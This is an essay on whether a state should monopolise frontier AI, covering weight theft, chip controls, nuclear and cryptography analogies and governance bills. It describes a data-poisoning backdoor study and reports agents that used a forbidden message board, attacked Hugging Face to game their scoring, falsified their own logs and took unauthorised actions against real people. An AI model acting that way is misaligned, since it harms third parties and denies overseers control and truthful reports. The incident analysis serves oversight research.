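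Anthropic noticed the activity because Claude ran on computers it could monitor, and it closed the accounts. Nobody could monitor or cut off a spy agency running stolen weights on its own machines. The weights are also easy to move. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. A one-gigabit office connection can transfer that in about four and a half hours. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, the transfer takes about six months, which gives security staff many chances to notice it, and the model is probably out of date by the time it finishes.

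Exclusive control probably reduces these dangers, because there are fewer accounts to abuse and a state can require better guards and stricter vetting than a company would choose. But it also makes the remaining copies more valuable to a thief. Governments have not reliably kept such things secret before. The Shadow Brokers, for example, published the NSA's hacking tools. A stolen model could be worse than a stolen tool, because the thief could use it to make new tools. Restricting American models also doesn't stop hackers from using Chinese open-weight models, which require no account.

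### Behaviour hidden in training

An enemy may be able to influence a model before anyone uses it. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can publish. The enemy could plant documents there that teach the model a backdoor, meaning unwanted behaviour that appears only when a user types a particular trigger phrase.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, measured how many documents this takes. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a rare trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, then checked whether the trigger made each model produce gibberish while it otherwise behaved normally. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but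 about 250 were enough for models of every size tested.

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack either one. Those documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to poison a fixed share of the data, which would have meant more than 5,000 documents for the largest model. If the pattern continues, adding more clean text does not protect a large model.

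The experiment does not show that anyone can do this to a frontier model. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. Producing gibberish is also simple and fairly harmless. Teaching a model to insert subtle flaws into code whenever it sees a certain ministry's name might take many more documents or fail. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the backdoor has to survive later training. A state still has reason to worry, because a model that passes every ordinary test could contain a trigger that the testers never tried.

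State control changes whom a government has to trust. A US appeals court has treated a developer's influence over its model's training as a security risk. A government that trained its own model would no longer have to trust a company, but it would still need text from the internet and staff who could be spies. It could check its data more carefully than a company in a hurry. But if it kept the model secret, fewer outsiders would test it, and unexpected responses that thousands of public users might have noticed could go unreported. A government that instead downloads Chinese weights can test them freely and keep them, but it cannot inspect the training data unless the developer publishes it.

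### Agents that act outside their instructions

The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been testing them on computer security tasks and had meant to isolate them from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company investigating for METR. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

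Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, divided up the work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some recognised that this was outside their assignment and did it regardless. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small successful falsifications. The investigators had to rely on other AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. Those agents often made mistakes, and a small part of the activity was missing from the investigators' data.

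Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company. The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and login details, but the company found no evidence that they had altered the models it offers to the public.

Later that month, a similar problem occurred at AISI, a government laboratory, during a hacking exercise. The exercise comprised 122 runs across seven models, with internet access and with the developers' protective filters off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the exercise within about an hour of the first alert, three days after the behaviour had begun.

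AISI's *Incident Report* warns against reading too much into the incident. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity, some of the instructions contained errors, and the agents may have thought they were still in a simulation. AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people because it had not seen the need. But soldiers and spies also give unclear orders and set impossible tasks, and they would use agents like these with similar freedoms.

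State ownership would not have prevented either incident. A government could require better isolation and live monitoring, which AISI has now promised, but it can require private companies to adopt them too. Exclusive control would probably make such failures harder to learn from, because a secret programme has no reason to publish its mistakes or invite METR to examine them.

It could also make an accident look like an act of war. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it had reported the break-in to the police but still did not know which model was behind it. A company can wait for an explanation, but a defence ministry that finds foreign AI agents in its networks during a crisis may not. A government that had been running those agents in secret would struggle to prove that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

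## Is AI more like cryptography or nuclear weapons, and can a monopoly last?

Governments lost their near-monopoly on strong cryptography once outsiders had rediscovered the mathematics and businesses wanted to use it. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, but most countries still have no such weapons, largely because fissile material is very hard to make. Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons during training, which requires scarce chips, but it resembles cryptography once the weights are public. A state can therefore hope to stay ahead, but it can probably keep any particular capability to itself for only months.

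### Information that was born secret

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946, a year after Hiroshima. The Act gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It also made information about building bombs or producing that material secret from the moment anyone thought of it, until the Commission released it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". The rule covered private work too, so a physicist with no government job could break the law by telling a friend about a bomb design he had worked out himself.

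The Act ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. In a 1944 document that Congress had not seen, President Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill that this cooperation would continue after the war. Britain started its own programme in January 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952. The United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also built a hydrogen bomb. American secrecy had delayed Britain's programme by several years and made it much more expensive, but had not stopped it.

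Secrecy delayed the Soviet Union less than American officials expected. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet project a year or two. Access to uranium mattered at least as much as spying. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway describes a severe uranium shortage. Soviet teams eased it by finding about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought had saved about a year.

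The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years, but this did not let it dictate terms to the Soviet Union. The Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when they had no atomic bomb and the United States had about 50.

The born-secret rule faced its main legal test in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November. As in Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption code, the government gave way before the courts had settled the constitutional question.

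### Why the material mattered more than the secret

A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is hard to separate because it is chemically almost identical to the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, assumes that a simple bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Even a perfect process would need about three and a half tonnes of natural uranium to produce that much (25 ÷ 0.007). The United States spent more than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget on the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and about 4 percent on the laboratory that designed the bombs.

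In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to bomb secrets to design a nuclear weapon from public literature. In less than three years, they produced a design that the laboratory judged workable. So by the 1960s secrecy about the basic design protected very little, but a group with the same design still could not have built a weapon without uranium.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Eighty years after Hiroshima, nine countries had them. Inspections of fissile material, limits on exporting the equipment to make it, and American promises to defend allies all helped limit the spread, and some governments decided they were safer without a bomb. These controls did not stop every country. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan stole designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands and took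 them to Pakistan. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed about a decade to build the plants and make enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

### CoCom, a control that partly worked

The United States and its allies also tried to keep computers from the Soviet Union. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted 45 years and eventually had 17 members. Its early lists of controlled goods even included typewriters. Galeev and Sastry explain in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that no treaty bound the members, and that only the United States controlled what happened to goods after the first sale.

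Soviet buyers constantly got round the rules, and Western governments mostly overlooked it. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied equipment for computer-controlled machine tools that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The Norwegian trade ministry had listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant. This time, Washington imposed sanctions on Kongsberg and banned Toshiba products.

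Galeev and Sastry nonetheless judge that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Their evidence suggests that much of this success was due to the Soviet system itself, because an embargo does more damage to a country that wastes what it manages to get. Ministries bid against each other for the same smuggled machines, and a truck factory, a weapons plant, the state tourism agency and the Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer.

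China is a harder target because it has large export markets, recruits engineers from leading foreign chip companies and can retaliate by withholding rare earths, the metals used in many electronic products. CoCom was also in place before transistors transformed the industry, whereas Washington now has to build a coalition during the race. Imposing controls alone is like "damming half the river", according to Eric Hirschhorn, who once ran the US export-control bureau.

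### Three technologies compared

| | Cryptography | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | None | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips and electric power |
| Ease of copying | Almost free | Easy for designs, impossible for material | Easy for weights, but running them can be expensive |
| Private ownership | Little before the 1970s, then widespread | None | Almost all |
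| Civilian demand | Small until the internet | Large for power, none for bombs | Very large |
| Independent discovery | About six years for the public-key idea | Four years, with spies' help | Usually months |
| Can others observe its use? | Rarely | Tests, yes; production, often | The provider can see hosted use; private use is hidden |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but they make a weaker barrier. A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year. Chips are also ordinary commercial goods, so a government can't treat every graphics card as suspicious the way it can every unexplained kilogram of enriched uranium.

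Anyone can copy open weights, but running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the recommended set-up in a Mozilla report has at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. The best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the leading model on the index Mozilla used. The cost of running big models therefore restrains criminals more than governments.

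Governments had cryptography and nuclear weapons first and tried to keep them, but private companies built frontier AI. A government that wants a monopoly on it must first take control from those companies. They already have hundreds of millions of customers, who can switch suppliers. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that in June 2026, after the Commerce Department's order, use of leading American models on the marketplace OpenRouter rose by two-thirds from the previous month, while use of the leading Chinese ones tripled.

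Independent discovery is quick because the basic methods are public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The Chinese developer Z.ai began in 2019 and released its first GLM model in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026).

Training an AI model is harder to detect than testing a nuclear weapon. An American aircraft detected the 1949 Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust over the Pacific. Training a better model leaves no such trace. Outsiders may notice a data centre because it uses a great deal of electricity, but they can't tell from its power use whether it is training a model to break codes or running a shopping assistant.

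### How many months behind?

The lag between closed models and open-weight ones is the best public measure of how long a capability stays exclusive. For each open-weight model, Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer, finds the first closed model that scored at least as well and counts the time from its release to the publication of the open model's weights. He uses a frozen version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, because later versions changed the tests. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most lags are between two and six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

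The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro took 64 days to catch up with a proprietary U.S. model. By 3 December 2026, 29 days later, no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a better open model. If that happened every 90 days, with a 64-day lag at each release, the average lag would be about 109 days. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) incorrectly gives 93 days as the time the Chinese model took to catch up.

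Other estimates are mostly longer:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Best open models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
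| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, so tests they have never seen are more informative. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI ran the government's own set, which included private tests, and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Epoch AI warns that its own figure may be too low because developers can tune models to public tests and because companies keep some of their best models unreleased. A government with access to those unreleased models has a longer lead than public comparisons show.

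How Kimi K3 compares with the leading models depends on the task. Within a day of its release in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). So the lag is longer in hacking, the ability that worries security officials most. But it has shrunk there too, from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports.

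A shorter lag in months can still mean a larger gap in ability, because the frontier now moves faster. In early 2025, METR first estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a developer with a four-month lead had models that could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as its rival's could (2^(4/7)). At METR's newer estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, the same lead means tasks about 2.2 times as long.

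Mozilla, by contrast, estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and it estimates much slower growth for closed models than METR does. If METR is right, open models are not catching up on this measure.

### Distillation and theft

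Much of the catching up comes from public research and hard work, and some of the rest probably comes from distillation, which means training on a better model's answers. In late July, within a week of K3's release, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Developers treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model, but those terms are hard to enforce against a company in Beijing.

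A laboratory can distil a model only if it can query it, so a developer can slow distillation by limiting access. Distillation also copies abilities unevenly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests this as a possible reason for K3's weak results on exploits. The likely mechanism is that American models refuse most requests for attack code, which leaves few such answers to learn from. If so, the filters on public models also protect the American lead in hacking, but they do little to protect the lead in ordinary programming, where models have to answer customers' requests.

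A state that stole a model's weights would avoid these limits. A 2024 RAND report described 38 ways to attack the computers and people that guard a model's weights. Weights can also leak without spies. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted the weights on a public forum. Soviet engineers still had four years of work to do after Fuchs described the bomb, but a state that stole weights and had enough chips could use the model almost at once. It would get only one version, though, and to keep up with the leader it would have to steal each new model or learn to build its own.

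### Did the chip controls fail or buy time?

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The supply of these chips is unusually easy to control at its source because it depends on TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that the controls failed. By their account, China's gap narrowed over three years of tightening, and scarcity may have pushed Chinese laboratories to develop cheap, efficient models and give them away. They write that a commercial AI model "is not enriched uranium", since cutting off customers drives them to other suppliers. They also note that when Washington allowed limited sales of a better chip, the H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it so that demand would go to Chinese chipmakers.

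The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited American chips. They might have matched American models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train, about 25 times as many as the largest Chinese model released by October 2026. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money. After the rules were tightened in November 2026, Moonshot expected to release models less often.

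The White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for its models, according to Inc. Russia. If that is true, some chips got past the controls, but Moonshot's use of them also suggests that it could not find an equally good substitute at home.

Both sides can explain the H200 decision. Graylin and Rosenwasser take it as a sign that China is not putting the AI race above everything else. It could also mean that the government accepts slower models for a few years so that it never has to depend on American chips again. If so, the controls delayed China but also shortened the time they would remain useful. The evidence best supports the view that the controls have limited how much computing power China can use for training, which probably adds months to its lag, but have not kept it away from the frontier.

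### Could AI enforce its own monopoly?

Leicht argues that AI could make a monopoly more durable than earlier ones. A government could use its best models to watch for rivals developing similar systems, track where advanced chips go and how people use them, and speed up its own research to widen the gap. Older technologies did not help their owners keep others from developing them. Having a better cipher did not let the NSA stop programmers from writing their own, and, in Leicht's comparison, nobody can keep fire from others by making a very big fire.

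The idea is most convincing for chips. CoCom often lost track of machines once they left the factory, and the US export bureau has had similar trouble with AI chips. A model that could compare customs records, company registers, satellite images and electricity use might find smuggled chips that overworked inspectors would miss. Governments could also require cloud companies to let such models check customers' workloads for unlicensed training.

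Finding a rival's project does not stop it, though. American officials can prosecute a company in California and put pressure on one in Malaysia, but they have no authority over a laboratory in Hangzhou that trains on Chinese chips. They could sabotage it, which would be a hostile act against a nuclear power, or try to develop AI faster. AI also cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Enforcement by AI would therefore work better against a state's own companies and allies than against the rival it most wanted to stop.

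Leicht presents the argument as following from a belief in "truly powerful AI systems", and it depends heavily on AI becoming that powerful. If AI research sped up enough for the leader to move years ahead before anyone noticed, the leader might have options that no government has now. Until then, a government needs a long lead to build the surveillance that is supposed to preserve that lead. It would also have to trust agents like those that attacked Hugging Face with far more power than they had during the attack.

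### Keeping a capability and keeping a lead

A leader in AI can stay ahead for years without a lasting monopoly on any ability. Suppose a rival stays exactly five months behind for ten years. The leader has the better model throughout, but each ability it gains is exclusive for only five months. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", which fits the pattern since 2024.

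To keep its lead, a state needs a continuing supply of money, chips and researchers, and secrecy helps only a little. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and that the long-term gap depends mostly on economics. A government that sought exclusive control by cutting a laboratory off from its customers would therefore remove both its revenue and that feedback. China's proposed export controls could also make open-weight models lag further behind if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models, but this would give more exclusive capabilities to Beijing rather than Washington.

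The value of a lead depends on whether old abilities remain useful. RedMonk analysts, cited by @IT, think open models became "good enough" for practical work by April 2026, or July at the latest, when they matched closed models from the previous November. A hospital that needs a program to summarise its records may then care little about who has the best model, but an intelligence agency trying to enter a well-defended network still cares. But all the lags in the table are shorter than the nine months at which restriction broke even in the earlier illustrative model, so a state that restricts an ability to keep it exclusive will often lose more than it gains.

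In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network from start to finish. By the end of July anyone could download Kimi K3, which had done it once in ten attempts. The ability had been exclusive to closed models for less than four months, although the best closed models were still more reliable, succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten.

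## Should a state hold such a monopoly, and what are the alternatives?

A state can probably keep a given AI capability to itself for only a few months, but it could try to stay ahead by taking control of all frontier development in the country. People who favour this usually want a single national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. Critics fear that such a project would provoke rival states and give too few people too much power. Most would leave development to several companies and give public bodies a limited power to stop dangerous models.

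### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AGI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would have some form of one by 2027 or 2028. He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin, with companies doing much of the work and a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site.

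His first reason is security. A company that vets its staff, isolates its computers and slows down its researchers loses time to competitors that don't. A government can impose the same precautions on everyone, and it has counter-intelligence officers to catch spies.

A single project would also end the race among American companies. Suppose three American companies are a month apart and the best foreign one is five months behind the leader. The leader can spend only a month on extra safety work before a domestic competitor overtakes it. If the three merged, they could spend up to five months. The five-month gap is realistic, since most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind.

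Finally, the Pentagon's democratic argument against Anthropic applies even more strongly to a technology that might be as powerful as a new class of weapon. Aschenbrenner thinks that leaving such power to a start-up would be absurd, and that only a government has a suitable chain of command.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. It proposed milder measures than that phrase suggests: long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act for the supplies they need. These measures would not have stopped other companies from training their own models, so the programme would have been a large subsidy rather than a monopoly. Critics noted that the commission offered little evidence that China was itself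 racing towards AGI.

### Would a national project provoke rivals?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the belief that motivates such a project also makes it dangerous. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would let the United States overpower China, then China has a strong reason to stop the project by sabotage or war. If it would not, the United States has much less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman add that rushing makes the winner more likely to lose control of its own AI.

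They conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Some invented payoffs show the difference. Let each state get 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and let a state that holds back while the other races get 0. If racing alone is worth 5, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. But if racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner may lose control or come under attack, the best choice depends on the probability *p* that the other side holds back. Holding back is then better when

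4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.5.

On this view, a government gains more from being able to check the other side's restraint than from moving faster. Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that *p* is low, since secret training runs are hard to detect and neither government trusts the other. They may also think that racing alone is worth more than 3.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any state close to dominance in AI can expect rivals to disable its project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on its data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A huge government site in the desert would be easy to find by satellite.

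A rival may misjudge how close a project is to success, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war it was meant to prevent. Keeping AI in private hands doesn't remove this danger, because a private laboratory with the same models would also look threatening. But a national project adds a declared intention to win, which makes it much harder for Beijing to assume that the laboratory only wants to sell software.

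### Would it help a few people seize power?

People who try to seize a state have always needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of these soldiers and officials. They worry about AI workers that obey a leader rather than the law, loyalties that insiders secretly train into a model, and a small group having sole access to the best tools for hacking and planning.

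A monopoly makes it much more likely that one group will have sole access to the most capable models. If several developers have comparable models, Congress, the courts or the opposition could use one company's model to check what another's is doing. With only one project, the people who control it may also control the only system able to expose them. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want several independent institutions to have access to the most capable models, and outside auditors to check the models for hidden loyalties.

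Defenders of a national project reply that the head of a private laboratory could attempt the same thing, with fewer legal checks than a president faces. That is true, but it is a better argument for auditing companies than for merging them. A merger would put the same power in one place and rely on courts and legislators to restrain officials whose work they may not be allowed to see.

### Would it slow the work and hide it?

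Writing for R Street, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer argues that a national project would replace competition with political favour, because companies would focus on pleasing officials, who would protect the companies they depend on. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board that regulated airline routes and prices under President Carter. Kahn concluded that the board protected existing airlines so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it. More recently, the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar power over an AI company could press it to change what its models tell people.

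A merged project that pooled the computing power of three equal laboratories could train with three times as much as any one of them. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2024, tripling it equals about nine and a half months of growth (log 3 ÷ log 4 = 0.79 years). But the project would gain this only once, and it would give up two independent teams that might have found a better method.

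Dean Ball's main concern about a state monopoly is secrecy. Ball was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and in June 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a frontier policy team, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported. His new employer would lose much from a state monopoly, though he says he would object to one under any president. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he describes a future in which intelligence agencies test models the public has never heard of against standards nobody can see. He argues that a society works out how to handle a new technology by having many people think about it at once, and he contrasts this with a process run by perhaps 20 officials, 15 of whom know little about AI.

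Ball himself calls the NSA's experts excellent. Publishing the exact tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. This risk justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not hiding which models the agency reviews or what it decides.

### One project or several

Forethought, the research group that published the paper on coups, had already compared the two arrangements in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It found the effect on the race with China unclear, because a merger would end competition at home but might make China speed up. The effect on security was also unclear, because a merged project would be better guarded but also a more attractive target. Only the effect on power was clear, because a merger would remove the checks that several projects can place on one another. Forethought tentatively concluded that centralising was probably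 a bad idea, and that making either arrangement safer was a better use of effort than pushing for a merger.

On present evidence, the case against a state monopoly seems stronger. The benefits of merging developers into one state project depend on how well the government would run it and how rivals would respond, while the merger itself would remove independent checks. The balance could change if spies repeatedly stole companies' model weights, or if researchers urgently needed a long pause that no company could sustain alone. But both problems have partial remedies that leave several developers in place, such as compulsory security rules and a law that lets competitors agree to slow down.

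### Who would decide, and by what standard?

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers, its own resources and safeguards against capture by industry. The agency would apply the same process to every developer. Kahn's experience with the airline board is a warning for any such agency. Rasser answers that the government already behaved like a captured agency in June 2026, when it acted on a competitor's unvalidated claim.

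Leicht would divide the state's growing control rather than resist it. Civilian agencies would share power over AI with intelligence agencies, Congress with the president, and outside bodies with the government. Several institutions are harder to capture than one, though they may respond more slowly in an emergency.

A government can keep its tests secret while publishing the rules for when they apply. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export rules long published the encryption key lengths or processor speeds that triggered a review, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. De Mooy proposes the same for AI, so that a developer could predict before the end of training whether its model needed review. If the reviewers missed a fixed deadline, the developer could release the model.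 Officials would have to give a written reason for any restriction and name the legal power behind it, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. But public, predictable rules can still do harm, as the old encryption limits did by weakening everyone's security.

The choice of threshold also affects which models a law would cover. De Mooy treats computing power as a useful first screen but a poor measure of danger, since later training can add abilities with little extra computing. The main House bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level no Chinese model released by October 2026 had reached. In June, Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, combined with a test of the developer's revenue or research spending, according to Quartz (2026). The largest Chinese models would meet that computing threshold.

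The two companies disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not forbid the release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan (2026), in a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that the requirement's strength is limited by CAISI's capacity. Suppose five laboratories each release a covered model every two months, or 30 models a year in total, and each evaluation takes one team six weeks. CAISI would need four full teams, and with fewer, some models would be released without a completed evaluation.

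Anthropic's public framework would let the government block a model, but a draft bill that the company was circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, would make this harder. Officials would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

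### Could an international body do it?

An American agency cannot reassure countries that fear the United States will cut them off. Rasser suggests that allies eventually recognise each other's reviews. OpenAI wants the network of national AI safety institutes to develop shared tests, which might later help governments check whether others are following agreed safeguards. An early House draft told American agencies to form coalitions on AI standards with like-minded governments but expressly excluded China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Such coalitions could make testing more consistent, but they would not cover China, the country that supporters of an American project most want to beat.

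Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose a more ambitious model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was a consortium that several governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States led it and at first held most of the votes, but other members shared the ownership and the service. An AI project built this way would give allies a say in its decisions and a claim to access its systems. It would still be a monopoly if members banned rival projects, and China could find it as threatening as a purely American one.

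A body that included China would have a narrower task, such as checking limits on training. Inspectors can count chips in a declared data centre much more easily than they can tell what the chips are computing, so a first agreement would probably limit large clusters of chips rather than particular models. Such a limit would help with the trust dilemma, but only if governments could also find undeclared data centres.

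| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Mooy's rules | Government reviewers | Public thresholds, classified tests | Another authority |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | Methods CAISI has yet to develop | Little need, as CAISI cannot block |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Higher courts |
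| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, defined by law | A department hearing, then a court |
| Intelsat-style consortium | Member governments, by weighted vote | The founding treaty | Whatever the treaty provides |

### What Congress had done by December 2026

None of the main frontier AI bills had become law. The draft that FedScoop described would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released it in June and then split it into separate bills. Eleven of these cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

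The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Trahan has since been rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not backed the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that Trahan had published only an outline of the new version.

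The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. The bill might therefore not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in a test and used an unreleased model.

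A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

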